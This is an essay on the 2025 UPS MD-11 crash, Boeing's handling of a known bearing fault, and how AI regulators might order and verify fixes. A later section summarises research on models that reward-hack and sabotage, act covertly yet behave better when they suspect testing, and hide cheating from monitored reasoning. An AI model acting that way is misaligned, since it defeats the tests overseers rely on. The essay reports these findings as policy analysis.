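A pylon attaches the engine to the wing. At the back of the pylon, two metal lugs, side by side, hold a single bearing. The bearing is a steel ball inside a ring, called the race, which has a grease groove around its inner surface. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*, fatigue cracks had started all the way round the edge of this groove and accounted for about 75 per cent of the fracture that split the race in two. Both lugs had also broken, and the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes fatigue cracks in each.

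Boeing had known since 2002 that the race could break. It had calculated that if one lug failed, the other would hold the engine. But a broken race changes how the lugs share the load and can damage both. The second lug was therefore a poor backup, much like the backup in the tail of the Boeing 707 lost at Lusaka.

Aviation Week reconstructed the history from evidence at an NTSB hearing in May 2026.

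| Date | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | An operator found a race in two pieces and a bent lug | Boeing advised replacing the bearing at once and the lugs' supporting structure later |
| August 2007 | FedEx found a broken race and told the FAA | Boeing approved a new bearing, apparently without knowing that the old one had broken |
| September 2007 | Mechanics found a broken race and a cracked lug on an aircraft with 6,058 flights | Boeing's review board decided it was "not a safety issue" |
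| May 2008 | Boeing recommended a redesigned bearing without the groove, in a service letter | UPS decided that it need not act |
| By early 2009 | Boeing received three more reports, one of them from UPS and another involving a bent lug | Boeing added the UPS case to its 2007 file |
| February 2011 | Boeing updated its letter, again without mentioning damage to lugs | UPS reached the same decision |
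| 2020 to 2022 | Operators found three more failures | Nobody reported the last one to Boeing or the FAA |

The NTSB identified ten earlier failures. Operators had reported seven to Boeing and four to the FAA, but only two to both. Five were therefore known to Boeing alone and two to the FAA alone, so even a careful analyst at either organisation would have had an incomplete record.

The missing detail about the cracked lug of September 2007 mattered more than the missing cases. Melanie Violette, an FAA adviser, told the hearing that it never entered the review process, and that the verdict "might very well have been different" if it had. Boeing no longer has its analysis of the 2002 failure, and its witness could not explain why the company had reported some cases to the FAA and not others.

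Boeing also gave its advice in a service letter, the mildest of the three kinds of notice. The 2011 version told airlines of four broken bearing races on three aircraft, but also that a failure would not endanger flight. Boeing recommended replacing worn bearings with the redesigned type but still allowed airlines to fit the old one. The Louisville aircraft appears to have still had the old type 17 years after Boeing first recommended the new one.

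Boeing's assessment of the danger contradicted a 1980 bulletin from McDonnell Douglas, which designed both the DC-10 and the MD-11. The bulletin, which former accident investigator Jeff Guzzetti pointed to in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), called a failure of this race a "safety of flight condition". Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997.

### The inspections that were due

UPS had followed its inspection schedule, which required a check of the left rear mounting every 72 months. Its mechanics had last done this check in October 2021, so the next was not due until October 2027. They had greased the bearing 17 days before the accident.

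In 2007 Boeing had defended its conclusion partly by citing two kinds of visual check. Each was due every 60 months, and they were staggered so that someone would look at the mounting every 30 months. UPS did both checks on the same day, and at longer intervals. The mounting had last been checked four years before the engine came off.

More frequent checks might not have been enough. Mechanics were supposed to look for pieces of the race sticking out beyond the lugs, which happens only after the race has broken completely. The bearing is also hard to see without removing the engine. Funk (2026) reported in *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew* that Boeing had added an improved procedure to the maintenance manual but, according to UPS, never to the approved schedule that would have made it compulsory. A maintenance contractor told investigators that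 UPS had asked its mechanics to check for corrosion, not for a failed bearing.

A more thorough inspection of the lugs was originally due after 19,900 flights. In 2014 Boeing asked the FAA to raise the limit to 29,260, based largely on a calculation of fatigue life, and the FAA agreed. (The NTSB gives the limit for this aircraft as 29,200.) The Louisville aircraft had made 21,043 flights, which was past the old limit but more than 8,000 short of the new one.

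The older limit would probably have led to a closer look at this aircraft, but it was hardly safe either. Mechanics had found the cracked lug in 2007 after only 6,058 flights, which should have cast doubt on any calculation that put the first inspection at 19,900, and even more on one that put it at 29,260. De Havilland had at least tested a cabin before relying on a long service life, whereas Boeing proposed a figure almost five times the number of flights after which a lug had already failed in service.

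### Grounding and return to service

UPS stopped flying its MD-11s on 7 November, on Boeing's recommendation. The FAA issued an emergency directive the next day and on 14 November extended it to the DC-10 and MD-10. Together the orders covered 167 aircraft registered in the United States.

The second order, published in the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025), shows that a regulator can act while knowing little about a fault. The cause was still under investigation, and the order identified no faulty part, described no repair and gave no estimate of cost. It prohibited further flight until the operator had inspected each aircraft and corrected any faults by a method that a named FAA office had approved. The FAA called this an interim action and invited comments after the order was in force. Unlike the British authorities in March 1954, the FAA required a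 reason before letting each aircraft fly.

UPS then inspected its 26 remaining MD-11s and found broken races on three of them. All operators together had reported or recorded only ten such failures in the previous 23 years, so ordinary checks had probably been missing many more.

In April 2026 a member of Congress for Louisville, McGarvey (2026), urged the FAA to ground the MD-11 permanently. The agency instead approved Boeing's plan to return it to service, as BSS's *MD-11, aircraft in fatal crash, cleared for US flight once more* (2026) reported on 12 May. FedEx resumed flights that month, but UPS had chosen to retire its fleet. Operators must now inspect the mountings more often. According to Funk, they must also replace the bearings every 4,000 flights whatever their condition, which is a return to the safe-life method for that one part. The new limit is about two-thirds of the age at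 which mechanics found the cracked lug in 2007. That is not a wide margin if the lives of these bearings vary much, so the extra inspections still matter.

The NTSB has not yet published its finding on the cause. In closing remarks, its chair hoped to finish by May 2027 (NTSB, 2026). Lawsuits are also continuing. Focal News' *Judge Orders Boeing and Other Defendants to Release Withheld Documents* (2026) reported on 30 November that Boeing and the other defendants must give the victims' lawyers the documents they had given to investigators.

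Aviation already had a redesigned part, a reporting system and a legal power to compel the change. The mistake was deciding that the change was optional. A regulator for AI could make the same mistake, and it would also have to establish whether a change to an AI system had removed the flaw. The MD-11's mechanics did not face this problem, because anyone who fits a bearing without a groove knows that the groove is gone.

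### A recall of driving software

American road safety law already treats some learned systems as products that their makers can be required to fix. A company that decides its vehicles have a safety defect, including one in the software that drives them, must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days and remedy the defect free of charge.

In December 2025 Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, filed a recall for about 3,000 vehicles because they could drive past a stopped school bus with its lights flashing. By then Waymo had installed new software across the fleet without sending any car to a garage, which was far quicker than replacing bearings inside an engine mounting.

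After Waymo updated the software, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported further violations, and the NTSB opened an investigation in January 2026. Waymo could prove that every car had the new version, but only experience on the road could show whether the cars now stopped. By the rule of three, they would have to meet about 3,000 stopped school buses without a violation to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the violation rate was below one in 1,000 encounters.

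An order to change a learned system should therefore specify a result as well as an action, because otherwise the maker can comply and leave the danger in place. For the school-bus fault, the required result could be a maximum rate of violations, measured over a stated number of encounters by someone other than the maker.

### Legal powers over other AI systems

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can agree to changes in an AI medical device before they are needed. The maker of a medical device normally has to seek fresh authorisation for a significant change. Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024, the maker of an AI device can submit a plan with its original application. The plan lists the expected changes, the tests each new version must pass, and the risks. If a later change stays within the plan, the maker can release it without applying again.

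This kind of plan suits a model that looks for one disease in one kind of scan, because doctors can establish the right answers and the maker can test every new version on the same cases. Such a plan would be much harder to write for a general chatbot, since nobody can list everything that retraining might affect. The plan authorises improvements but does not require them. If a fault appears that the plan did not foresee, the FDA has to use its ordinary powers, including recalls.

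The EU's AI Act comes closer to an airworthiness directive. For high-risk systems, national authorities can require a company to correct the system, withdraw it from the market or recall it. For general-purpose models, Article 93 lets the European Commission ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine developers that do not comply. Under the original Act, these enforcement powers apply from August 2026. The powers are broad, but the Act does not specify what would prove that a developer had corrected a model.

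Congress has not given any American regulator a comparable power over frontier models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act, that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before release, which would give the regulator the kind of leverage the British minister had over the Comet. But blocking a model is drastic once hospitals and businesses depend on it. A regulator with no milder power, such as ordering the developer to fix a fault, might hesitate and leave the fault in service.

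Some changes would be easy to order and check. A regulator could require a developer to disconnect an agent from a payment system, restore an earlier version, or add an ordinary program that blocks certain actions. An inspector can verify each of these much as they would verify a new aircraft part. Changes are harder to order and check when the fault is in the model's weights and the remedy is more training.

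### Whether retraining removes a fault

Good evidence shows that training can reduce a fault that someone has already measured. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026) had AI agents work on ten such faults in small open models, including deception and flattery. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. A regulator's order would usually concern such a fault, since someone would have to document it first. If agents can find a remedy quickly, developers will have less excuse for a long delay.

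But a lower score on a test does not show that the source of the behaviour is gone. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and then began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage. After ordinary safety training based on chat conversations, the model behaved well in tests that resembled chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A regulator who had ordered the company to fix the model and checked the result only with chat prompts would have approved the repair. More varied safety training was more effective.

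Test results are harder to interpret when a model is aware of being tested. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly against its instructions. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also reasoned more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that such reasoning made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use. A regulator could not reasonably dismiss a thirtyfold reduction for this reason, but it also could not assume that the rate in real use would be 0.4 per cent.

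Google's accidental penalty on its model's written reasoning shows why the target of a required change matters. An order to eliminate mentions of cheating would have made that model's behavior worse while making it appear to improve.

Retraining a model to fix one behaviour can also damage others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The researchers chose harmful training data, so a repair made in good faith is unlikely to go so badly wrong. But the experiment shows that a narrow change in training can have wide effects that no one would expect from its purpose.

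Changes to aircraft can have side effects too, as with the 707's strengthened stabiliser. But engineers can usually trace how a thicker panel alters the loads on nearby parts, so they can leave distant parts out of the new tests. Developers have no comparable way to identify which of a model's behaviours retraining could not have changed. They therefore need to test a retrained model as a new one, since evidence from the old version only partly applies.

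Retesting everything after a repair can produce false alarms. Suppose a developer compares 200 other behaviours before and after the repair, and investigates any difference that would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time. Even if the repair had no side effects, about ten behaviours would appear to have changed. A stricter threshold would remove most of these false alarms but would also miss small, real changes. A sensible developer would retest the behaviours that stand out, using new prompts, and then release the new version to a small share of users first.

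This could take too long in an emergency. The regulator could then order the developer to restrict the model at once, by removing a tool or blocking a type of request, and set a later deadline for the retraining. The FAA did much the same with the MD-11 when it grounded the aircraft in November and approved a lasting fix in May.

### Copies that an order can reach

When a developer runs a model on its own servers, it can change the version that every customer uses within a day or so. Nobody has to find the copies, and no customer can decide, as UPS did, that the advice does not require action. But a bad repair also reaches every customer just as quickly. Businesses that have tested their software with the old version may find it no longer works with the new one, so a directive would have to state whether they could keep the old version for a time and under what restrictions.

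Customers often cannot tell when a model has changed, so a legal order would need to be accompanied by a public record of the faulty versions, the corrected version and the date of the change. A hospital could then check whether its own system had contained the fault.

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot alter their copies and may not know who has them. It can publish a corrected version and urge people to use it, which amounts to a service letter, but users can retrain the corrected model until the fault returns.

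A regulator could still limit the use of some of these copies by ordering websites to stop distributing the faulty version and companies to stop offering services based on it. That would protect many ordinary users, who rely on such services instead of running models themselves. It would do little to stop someone who had kept a private copy to exploit the fault, for example to get instructions for making a weapon. For faults of that kind, requiring a change is effective only before the developer releases the weights.
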